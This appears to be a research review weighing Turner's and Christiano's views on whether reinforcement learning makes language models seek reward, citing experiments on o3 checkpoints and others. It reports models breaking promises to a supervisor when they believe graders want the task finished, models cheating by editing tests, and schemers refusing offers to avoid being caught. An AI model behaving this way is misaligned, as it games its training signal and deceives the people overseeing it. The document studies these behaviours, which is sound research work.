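This is compatible with both Turner's and Christiano's views. A patchwork resembles what Turner expects. Mallen and Shlegeris argue that a patchwork does worse on unfamiliar tasks, and that training on those tasks would strengthen a more general motive, such as seeking reward. But they think a patchwork may be enough if developers use only a few kinds of reward. They admit that their model won't help much if early training determines what the agent later tries. An agent penalised for a crude cheat might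 never try a subtler one that would have worked, just as Turner's agent never enters the maze.

A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), adds that the model leaves out an AI's own reflection, which might be the main influence on its motives. Motives may also keep changing during deployment, in which case even a completed training run wouldn't settle them.

Anthropic's *Persona selection model* gives another account in which the length of training matters. It proposes that a language model learns to simulate characters in pretraining, and that later training mostly refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, a short run of later training should leave the Assistant's motives largely in place. Anthropic is less confident that this will still be true as reinforcement learning and other later stages get longer and more intensive.

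### Evidence from o3

Højmark and colleagues extended their test from coding style to honesty in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They again trained copies of o3 checkpoints on invented documents. One copy read that graders reward finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other read the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish the task.

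| Checkpoint | Breaks promise when grader wants the task finished | Breaks promise when grader wants honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The change in belief multiplies the odds of breaking the promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by about 68 at the late one. This is what we would expect from Christiano's argument, and it is hard to explain if the late model's behavior doesn't depend on what graders want. But the documents lowered promise-breaking at the early checkpoint under both beliefs, probably by drawing attention to honesty, so the difference between the two rates is more informative than either rate alone. These results come from a single run without safety training.

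Some evidence also suggests that the tendency carries over between tasks. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that had learned to cheat by editing the tests when Redwood Research trained them on coding tasks. The documents never mentioned that trick. Even so, when the team reversed which of two coding styles the grader was said to prefer, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted toward the grader's choice by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The shift in Kimi K2.5 was only 15 points, up from 2, so the amount of carry-over seems to vary a lot.

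In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a model increasingly favoured hints about reward over direct instructions as training went on. The released o3 did this less than the two training checkpoints, and a reader suggested that safety training between those checkpoints and the release may explain the drop. If so, more reinforcement learning of one kind increased the tendency, and later training reduced it.

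Anthropic's results for Claude Fable 5 are more mixed. According to system card passages quoted under a LessWrong summary of the o3 study, suppressing the model's internal representation of being graded lowered its reward, but mostly changed superficial behaviours, such as habits of style and presentation.

### What would change their minds

None of this proves Turner wrong by the standard he has set. That standard requires a system trained by ordinary reinforcement learning to choose reward over finishing the task more than 70 per cent of the time across varied situations, and also to try to influence the reward signal itself. The late checkpoint came closest to the first requirement in the promise test. When it believed that the grader wanted honesty, it broke its promise only 9 per cent of the time, even though keeping it meant leaving the task unfinished. But the test covers only one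 kind of situation, and keeping a promise isn't an attempt to influence the reward signal. Højmark and colleagues use a broader definition, under which a model seeks reward to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes graders want. They don't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to protect another goal. Some of the remaining disagreement is therefore about whether to call the behaviour reward-seeking.

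The remaining disagreement is about how far reward-seeking carries over to other tasks. Developers could train copies of one model with different shares of flawed tests, then regularly check each copy on unfamiliar kinds of task. If the log-odds of reward-seeking on those tasks rose roughly in proportion to the number of steps times the advantage, Christiano's position would be much stronger, and developers could estimate how long a run might stay safe. If the model kept exploiting flawed tests but behaved normally elsewhere, even in very long runs, the evidence would favour Turner's position. Christiano's argument would also be weaker if a better-rewarded policy kept turning up in training but failed to spread. *Physics of RL* proposes similar experiments on simple models, in which researchers can measure, and perhaps set, the advantage and the amount of carry-over.

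Mallen and Shlegeris describe a test in which developers could credibly offer a finished model high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A reward-seeker should accept, but a refusal is harder to interpret because a schemer would also refuse in order to avoid being caught.
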